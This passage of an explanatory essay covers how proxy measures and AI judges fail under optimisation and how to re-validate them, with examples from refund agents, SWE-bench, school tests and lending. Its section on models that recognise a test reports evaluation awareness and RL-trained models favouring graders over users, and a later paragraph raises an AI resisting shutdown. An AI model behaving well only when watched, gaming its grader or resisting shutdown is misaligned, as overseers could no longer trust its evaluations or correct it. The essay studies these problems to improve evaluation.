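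Measuring the outcome every time can also be dangerous. Quinn and colleagues give the example of an agent that issues refunds. The surest way to test whether it can issue one is to let it, but nobody should send out real money just to grade an agent. They therefore used a limited number of known outcomes to improve a cheap AI judge. These outcomes came from 173 attempts at simulated customer-service tasks, in which a program had compared the final state of the database with the correct one. A language model then repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions until its verdicts agreed better with the outcomes.

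On tasks not used to rewrite the judge's instructions, the rate at which the judge passed failed attempts fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. This is a reduction of a third, amounting to three cases, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as often. The new instructions didn't significantly improve the judge's overall agreement with the true outcomes. The experiment illustrates well how to divide scarce outcomes between improving a proxy and checking it, but it is weak evidence that the new instructions improved the judge.

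### Delay, attribution and disagreement

Some outcomes arrive too late to be of use. Hiring committees have to decide before they know how significant a candidate's papers will be, and a developer may have replaced a model several times before its effects on society become clear. People can measure an earlier outcome instead, such as whether other researchers have repeated a paper's results within three years. But the earlier outcome is a surrogate endpoint, so it needs evidence that it predicts the later one.

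Even an outcome that appears quickly can change for reasons unrelated to the proxy. If CAST had given every patient the drug, doctors would have seen 8% of a group of heart attack survivors die within about ten months, and might have attributed the deaths to the patients' existing heart disease. Comparison with the placebo group revealed the harm. An organisation that applies a new metric everywhere at once has no comparison group. It can keep one by introducing the metric in some places first, preferably chosen at random.

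A harder problem arises when people disagree about the goal. Held-out data can show how well a risk score such as COMPAS meets each fairness criterion on new defendants, but not which criterion matters most.

The parties may still agree on some specific harms, such as wrongly keeping people in jail. An evaluator can report those harms separately and leave the trade-offs to whoever has the authority to make them. This falls short of measuring fairness, but it is enough to show that raising the score has hurt someone.

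### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the reasons testing only the finished model is not enough. Such awareness can make test results misleading. In the invented example below, both models behave perfectly whenever they detect a test.

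| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct in real use | 10% | 20% |
| Share of tests it recognises | 50% | 90% |
| Misconduct in tests | 5% | 2% |

Model B is twice as bad as Model A but looks better. A larger test would make both figures more precise, but they would still be wrong. The measure's error depends on the model, and a developer who selected for low misconduct in tests would tend to choose models that are good at recognising tests.

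Training could make this worse. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, describes earlier work with OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). As reinforcement learning continued in that work, models increasingly favoured what a grader preferred over what users had asked for. A model that has learned to look for the grader's preferences may also learn to detect when it is being graded.

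Evaluators can make tests more realistic, or examine records of what models do in ordinary use. The records are more convincing evidence because they show the behaviour people care about. But evaluators need access to them, and they usually belong to the company that built the model.

### Who holds the measure

A company that runs its own evaluations can choose which ones to report, as the vendor of the credit model did. It can also retrain a model until the results improve. Both are harder when someone else controls the measure. In late 2026, two leading AI companies announced that outside evaluators would work inside them.

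In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its reason was that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but outsiders who see the full evidence can publish their conclusions. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

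Dmytro Sizov (2026) quotes the main terms in the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

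On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, both during training and in internal use. Apollo Research can publicly explain the limits it worked under. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks finding out how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. This checks a set of proxies directly, which is rarer than testing the models themselves.

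Critics doubt that these arrangements go far enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but says that the terms fall short of its chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit.

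The point about authority seems the strongest. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Social ties are a reason for caution, though METR has contradicted the company. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a disagreement over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had said publicly that the effect was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR saw the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

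METR's correction changed how the public could read the number, but METR had calculated it from Anthropic's own figures. If those figures were wrong, METR's result was wrong in the same way. An outside evaluator who relies on the company's data, tests or AI judges meets the third condition better than the second. To make its errors independent of the company's, the evaluator needs evidence from another source, such as tests it wrote itself or records of harm from people who use the models.

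Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. But findings that do influence decisions can make the evaluation a target for optimisation. If a company retrained a model after each report until the evaluators stopped finding problems, the tests would gradually become part of the model's training, much as a leaderboard does for a persistent entrant. The Ladder deals with this by revealing as little as possible. Evaluators who publish detailed findings can't do that, so they will have to keep some tests secret and regularly write new ones.

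## Re-validating a measure over time

The validation of a proxy goes out of date, because it covers only the behaviour observed at the time, and optimisation changes that behaviour. The developer of trading agents, for example, had sound evidence only about agents much less cooperative than those selection later produced. *Re-validation* means testing again, after a period of optimisation, whether the proxy still predicts the held-out outcome.

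### Predictions that change their own outcome

Using a measure can change what it measures even if nobody tries to game it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict (*Performative Prediction*, 2020). If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, the high rate makes default more likely.

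*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a published forecast would change the economy. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered that forecasters can allow for a forecast's effect, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Suppose that when a traffic service predicts that a share *y* of drivers will take a road, a share 0.8 − 0.6*y* takes it. If the service predicted 80%, only 32% would take the road, but a prediction of 50% would come true.

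A prediction can cause harm even if it comes true. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and their formulas can also describe borrowers. In an invented example, a bank lends to two groups. At a standard interest rate, 70% of the riskier group and 30% of the safer group would default. The bank instead sets each group's interest rate by its predicted risk. For each percentage point that the prediction is above or below 50%, the group's default rate rises or falls by a quarter of a point from its level at the standard interest rate.

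| Model | Predicted default, riskier group | Actual default, riskier group |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted before the bank uses it | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Retrained once | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| Retrained twice | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Lowest prediction error | 90.0% | 80.0% |

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a *stable* model, one that best fits the data its own use produces, if the measure of error has a suitable shape and people respond weakly enough to the model. If people respond strongly, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains.

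A bank that checked only whether its predictions came true would approve of the stable model, although more of its riskier borrowers default than before. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, because the new data never contradict the model. In the last row, the bank exaggerates the difference between the groups and still has the smallest average squared error in the table. The exaggeration pushes each group's default rate closer to 0% or 100% (20% of the safer group now default), which makes defaults easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. Re-validation therefore has to check the level of the outcome as well as the accuracy of the prediction, preferably against a group to which nobody has applied the measure.

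### A procedure for checking again

The procedure needs an outcome measure that meets the conditions for being held out. It has five steps:

1. Before optimising, measure the proxy and the outcome on the same cases, and fit a line or curve that predicts the outcome from the proxy. Record the residual standard deviation, which is the typical distance between an outcome and its prediction.
2. Choose a tolerance, meaning the largest average shortfall in the outcome that would be acceptable, and a schedule of checks.
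3. Optimise until the next check is due. Then draw a fresh random sample of what the process now produces, and measure both the proxy and the outcome.
4. Subtract the predicted outcome from the actual one in each case, and average the differences. A negative average is a shortfall.
5. Continue, repair the proxy, replace it, or stop.

The timing of re-validation should depend on how strongly the measure is being optimised rather than on a fixed timetable. A department that doubles its reward for publications needs to re-validate sooner than one that keeps the reward unchanged, and a developer can schedule checks by how much training has changed the model.

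Fitting the outcome on the proxy also prevents a false alarm. The bank whose fairness score was half noise could expect models that scored 4 to have a true fairness of only 2. The fitted line already predicts 2, so the ordinary effect of picking high scorers does not show up as a shortfall. However, the line is least reliable at very high scores, where the check most depends on it, because few cases score that high before optimisation. A team can improve the line by picking the top scorers from a very large number of ordinary cases and including them in the baseline.

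In the last step, the team can continue if the data rule out a shortfall larger than the tolerance. If the outcome still rises with the proxy but from a lower level, repair may be enough. If it no longer rises with the proxy, the proxy needs replacing. *Who Drifted* (2026) illustrates the difference between these two cases with a cheap AI judge and a stronger one. On helpfulness, the cheap judge scored 0.13 too high, but its scores rose almost in step with the stronger judge's, so subtracting a constant removed most of the error. On verbosity, its scores carried almost no information, so no correction could fix them. Stopping is right if the outcome has fallen below its starting level, or if a mistake would do serious harm before the team finished a repair.

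A shortfall can also have other causes. A recession lowers repayment regardless of the bank's score, which is another reason to measure an untouched group at the same time. The measuring instrument may also have changed, for example if a company updated the model behind an AI judge. Rescoring a stored set of old answers would reveal this, since the answers themselves have not changed.

### Why the correlation is a poor alarm

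Checking only whether the proxy and the outcome still correlate can be misleading, because the correlation drops whenever all the scores become high, even if the proxy is sound. For example, if the outcome equals the proxy plus random variation with a standard deviation of 0.10, the correlation falls as the proxy scores move closer together.

| Situation | Standard deviation of the proxy | Correlation | Average shortfall |
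|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0 |
| After optimisation, sound proxy, all scores high | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0 |
| After optimisation, every outcome 0.10 worse than predicted, scores still varied | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.10 |

In the second row, the proxy predicts each outcome as well as before, but the correlation falls because the scores now differ so little compared with random variation. A team judging by the correlation would discard this good proxy and keep the failing one in the third row.

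Opposite errors can cancel in the average shortfall. If a judge overrates long answers and underrates short ones, the average may be zero. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) found that several AI judges looked reasonably well calibrated across all subjects combined, although their calibration had drifted substantially within individual subjects. A team with enough cases should therefore compute the shortfall separately for high and low scores, and for each important group.

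### How many cases a check needs

With a residual standard deviation of 0.10, a team that wants an 80% chance of detecting a shortfall of 0.03 at the 5% significance level needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10/0.03)² ≈ 88

fresh cases. This assumes that the team knows the baseline line exactly. In practice it has to estimate the line, and the estimate is less precise for scores far from the baseline average. The last column of the table allows for this, using a straight line fitted to 1,000 cases and optimised scores that average two standard deviations above the old mean.

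| Shortfall to detect | Fresh cases, baseline known exactly | Fresh cases, baseline of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32 | 38 |
| 0.03 | 88 | 155 |
| 0.02 | 197 | About 10,400 |
| 0.01 | 785 | No number is enough |

A team that saved money on the baseline can't make up for it later, since the process it wanted to observe has already changed.

A non-significant result does not show that the proxy is still sound. With 88 cases and a known baseline, the 95% interval extends about 0.02 on either side of the estimate. If the estimated shortfall is 0.01, the true one could be zero or slightly more than 0.03, so the team should collect more cases before deciding. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Even if nothing is wrong, twelve monthly checks at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one. The team can require stronger evidence at each check, or use "anytime-valid" tests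 like those in *Who Drifted*, which limit the overall risk of a false alarm however often the team checks.

### Re-validating a cooperation score

The Ethical Cooperation Score shares its assumptions with the simulation it was used to evaluate, so re-validating it would require outcomes that are not part of the score. Three candidate outcomes are fairly easy to measure.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What a shortfall would suggest |
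|---|---|---|
| Cooperation after the influence stops | End all messages, wait for their effect to wear off, then run more rounds | Pressure produced the cooperation |
| Consent after disclosure | Tell participants how someone chose the messages and why, then ask whether they accept this | The persuasion relied on concealment |
| Welfare of outsiders | Record what people outside the group gain or lose, such as the prices customers pay | The group cooperates at others' expense |

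The simulation's formula shows how the first outcome would work. Suppose nobody in the baseline groups influences anyone else, so groups differ in cooperation only because some members are more willing to help. A group that cooperates 83% of the time during the experiment will then do the same afterwards, as the fitted line predicts. But if a persuader raises a group of average agents from 65% to 83% without changing their dispositions, the group goes back to 65% when the messages stop. That is 18 percentage points below the prediction, six times a tolerance of 0.03, so even a small sample would reveal the gap.

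Consent is harder to interpret. People may approve afterwards because they don't like to admit that someone manipulated them, and a language model's answer may reflect its training more than what happened in the experiment. Consent therefore makes most sense as a measure for human participants, and someone other than the persuader should ask for it. The welfare of outsiders is the most important of the three measures when agents trade, because sellers who fix prices may keep cooperating after any influence stops and may consent enthusiastically.

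The team should test the three outcomes separately. If it averaged them, lasting cooperation could offset harm to customers, a weakness composite scores already have. Running three tests raises the risk of a false alarm, and keeping the overall risk at 5% would take about 117 cases per outcome instead of 88.

### Audit items inside school tests

American researchers have usually checked gains on state tests against the National Assessment of Educational Progress. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, list several drawbacks of this. Only three grades take the national assessment, and not every year. Its scale differs from those of the state tests, and pupils may not try as hard on a test without consequences. Koretz and Béguin propose putting *audit items* inside the high-stakes test instead. These questions test the same knowledge,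 but coaching is less likely to have covered them.

Coaching works because tests reuse the same kinds of question. One guide to the Massachusetts state test recommended memorising the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, since questions on Pythagoras's theorem usually had whole-number answers. A matching audit item could ask for the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 4 and 6, where neither ratio applies. Other audit items could cover parts of the curriculum that the test normally omits. If the share of correct answers rose from 60% to 72% on ordinary questions but only from 55% to 58% on audit items, 9 points of the 12-point gain would be suspect.

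Choosing when to add audit items is difficult. If they are there from the first year, researchers can put them on the same scale as the other questions before any coaching starts. But at that point nobody knows which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers may learn to recognise the audit items. One of the five designs that Koretz and Béguin describe therefore uses several sets of audit items, prepared in the first year and then rotated.

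Questions added later can target the tricks that teachers use. By then, though, coaching has made the repeated questions that link one year's test to the next look easier, which distorts the scale. Researchers can still compare schools, but they may underestimate how much scores have risen artificially overall. This is the same problem as a missing baseline, and one of the designs solves it by giving both kinds of question to pupils in another district or state, where the test carries no stakes.

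*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports the first three trials of audit items, in mathematics tests for three grades. In many comparisons, the gap between ordinary and audit items was related to factors that earlier research had linked to coaching, such as school poverty and whether a pupil had narrowly missed the "proficient" level the year before. Other comparisons showed no such relationship. The method can detect inflation that researchers already know about, but a small gap is not yet good evidence that scores are not inflated.

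### Recalibrating proxies and AI judges

Companies that run websites test changes on randomly chosen users, but often can't wait to see the long-term effect. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) describes how to build a short-term proxy from many earlier randomised experiments on a recommendation system. These experiments show what happened to the long-term outcome when a deliberate change moved the short-term metrics, which a correlation among users whom nobody had influenced would not show.

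The method weights each short-term metric by how closely it follows the long-term effect and how noisy it is. The smaller the new experiment, the more weight goes to precise metrics, even if they follow the long-term effect less closely. Each finished experiment can be added to the collection of past experiments, so re-validation becomes routine. The method assumes that the new experiment resembles the old ones, so an unfamiliar kind of change could still make the proxy unreliable, as a new kind of drug can for blood pressure.

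Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, apply nearly the whole procedure to AI judges. They generated answers to 4,961 prompts with five language-model set-ups and scored them with a cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano. They used scores from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, as the outcome. They used data from one set-up to fit a model that predicts the GPT-5 score from the cheap score, then tested whether its predictions were right on average for the other four. Three passed, including one that used a much larger model. The fourth, designed to give poor and confusing answers, scored 0.31 lower on average than predicted, on a scale from 0 to 1.

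Landesberg and Narayan recommend testing the judge's calibration against about 50 to 200 fresh outcomes for each new set-up or time period. If the test fails, the team should recalibrate the judge or refuse to report an absolute score. When Landesberg and Narayan skipped calibration and used raw judge scores, none of the 95% confidence intervals from 50 repetitions contained the true average.

Deliberately bad answers are easy to detect, and GPT-5's opinion is only a proxy for what people want, so an error that both judges make would go unnoticed. A smaller experiment, in which GPT-4o mini judged code it had written itself, is more persuasive. The automatic test results fell short of the prediction by 0.065, a gap that few people would notice by reading the code.

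If outcomes fall short of the old prediction, the prediction is wrong, but the judge has not necessarily deteriorated, because the share of good answers may have fallen. Suppose a judge approves 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. If half of all answers are good, 67% of the approved ones are good. If only 30% of all answers are good, that figure drops to 46%. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiments, calibrating on a sample with too few or too many positive cases biased the estimate by up to 0.14. An older method, which corrects for the judge's two error rates, avoided this bias, but its intervals were about nine times as wide in a comparison where the sample had the right share of positive cases.

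*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that when developers calibrate a judge once and use it for every model, even moderate differences in how the judge treats those models can distort the estimates, and comparisons between models suffer more. If the judge overrates one model by 3 points and underrates another by 3, each estimate is off by 3 but the gap between them is off by 6.

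Outcomes from real work would be better than another judge's opinion, but they are messy. *AutoRefine* (2026) calibrates judges of code against what later happened in the workflow. Whether a project accepts a change depends on much besides its technical quality, so a second model explains each outcome or discards it as unreliable. Nobody has yet independently checked a representative sample of the resulting labels.

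### Retiring a benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and AI companies used it as a standard measure of coding ability for more than a year. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and stopped using it on 23 February 2026, explaining the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the remaining problems were too hard or broken.

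OpenAI examined the 27.6% of the benchmark's 500 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems) had tests that rejected correct solutions. If nobody could pass those 82 without having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most about 84%, and any higher score would be evidence of memorised answers rather than skill. OpenAI also found that some of the problems and solutions had been in models' training data, and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

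Examining only the failed problems made sense for finding tests that reject good code, but finding tests that accept bad code would have required a random sample of all 500. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. This is closer to what users want from a programmer, and harder to reduce to a few automatic tests. It is still a proxy, and developers now have a reason to optimise for it.

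Neth defends replacing a benchmark once models do well on it, a practice often criticised as moving the goalposts. A benchmark is a proxy for an ability, so updating it is reasonable if a system passes without having the ability. This defence requires independent evidence that the ability is missing, because otherwise any success could count as a reason to change the test. OpenAI had such evidence, since it could show which tests were wrong.

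### Changing the proxy or stopping early

Neth has doubts about both remedies mentioned earlier, changing the proxy over time and stopping when the goal starts to fall. For the first remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure a feature's importance by how much the goal would gain if that feature received slightly more of the available resources. In Neth's example, where the goal is happiness plus beauty, resources used at the point (4, 2) produce four times as much beauty as happiness, so a good proxy would favour beauty there.

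Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy leads to the best possible state if it always includes the features that matter most and least, everything it leaves out stays constant, and their Compactness condition holds. Neth objects that people can hardly hold constant what they can't measure. He still accepts the broader lesson that a series of proxies, each valid for a while, can do better than any single one. Using several proxies at once can also help, though they may all miss the same feature.

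Stopping early needs less information, but Neth warns that effects may be delayed, and delay can be harmful. If the research department whose yearly output was worth √(12*n*) − *n* when it published *n* papers started with one paper and published one more each year, the value would peak at 3.0 in the third year. If the department learned the value of its research immediately, it would stop in the fourth year, when the value first fell, to 2.9. If it learned three years late, it would reach seven papers and a value of 2.2, less than the 2.5 it started with.

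Institutions may also have legal or political reasons to keep using a failing measure, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Neth regards the second problem as arguably easier than finding the right proxy for every situation. The re-validation procedure provides some of the knowledge needed to stop early, but it does not shorten the wait for outcomes. Where outcomes take years to appear, it is safer to increase optimisation pressure slowly.

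### Keeping the weights secret

Another way to make a measure last is to stop people from knowing exactly what it rewards. The economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer analysed this in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). Suppose a teacher has ten spare hours to divide between two subjects. If the school announces weights of 60% and 40%, the teacher does best by spending all ten hours on the first subject. Suppose instead that the school will toss a coin at the end of the year to choose one subject, and pay only for the hours spent on it. A teacher who spends all ten hours on one subject will be paid for either ten hours or none, while one who splits them evenly will certainly be paid for five. The average is the same, so a teacher who dislikes risk will split the time. Ederer and colleagues find that such schemes produce more balanced effort but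 also expose workers to more risk for the same amount of effort. They are most attractive where the employer badly needs both tasks done.

The argument assumes risk aversion, which ordinary reinforcement learning lacks. A model trained to maximise its average reward will treat random weights as if each were fixed at its average value, and will concentrate on whichever component earns the most reward. Secret but fixed weights are not much better, because the model can gradually learn them from its rewards.

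Secrecy has serious drawbacks when the measure is applied to people. Someone refused a loan or promotion under a secret formula can't tell what to improve or whether the decision was a mistake, and an official who sets the weights after seeing the results can favour a friend. Committing to the weights in advance and publishing them afterwards would prevent the favouritism, but people still wouldn't know the weights while they work. Keeping only the audit items secret seems a better compromise, as in an ordinary exam, where everyone can know the syllabus and how the marks count but not the questions.

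### When repair turns the outcome into a target

Each repair uses the outcome measure to improve the proxy, and the next round of optimisation targets the improved proxy, so the outcome measure gradually becomes part of the target. Reusing the same cases also makes the best-scoring repair look better than it is, as happens with the top entry on a leaderboard. If a team tests ten equally good repairs on the same 88 cases and the repairs' errors are independent, the one with the smallest shortfall will look about 0.016 better than it is, which is more than half of a 0.03 tolerance.

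Fresh cases solve that problem but not a worse one, which is that any consistent fault in the outcome measure will affect fresh cases too. For example, a team might keep repairing its cooperation score until participants say they consent to the way someone persuaded them. Optimisation would then favour any message that makes people say yes in the interview, including flattery that has nothing to do with respecting their choices. After several rounds, the consent rate would be as unreliable as the original score.

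A team can make its outcome measures last longer by using some for repairs and others only for checks, and by telling whoever runs the optimisation only whether to continue. It can also reserve one quite different kind of outcome that it checks rarely and never uses for repairs. For the cooperation score, this could be whether participants choose to come back a year later. Frequent small repairs use up outcome measures quickly, so it is usually better to wait for a clear shortfall and then make one substantial change. A team that has already used all its outcome measures for repairs can still reduce the optimisation pressure, which limits the damage from errors it can no longer detect.
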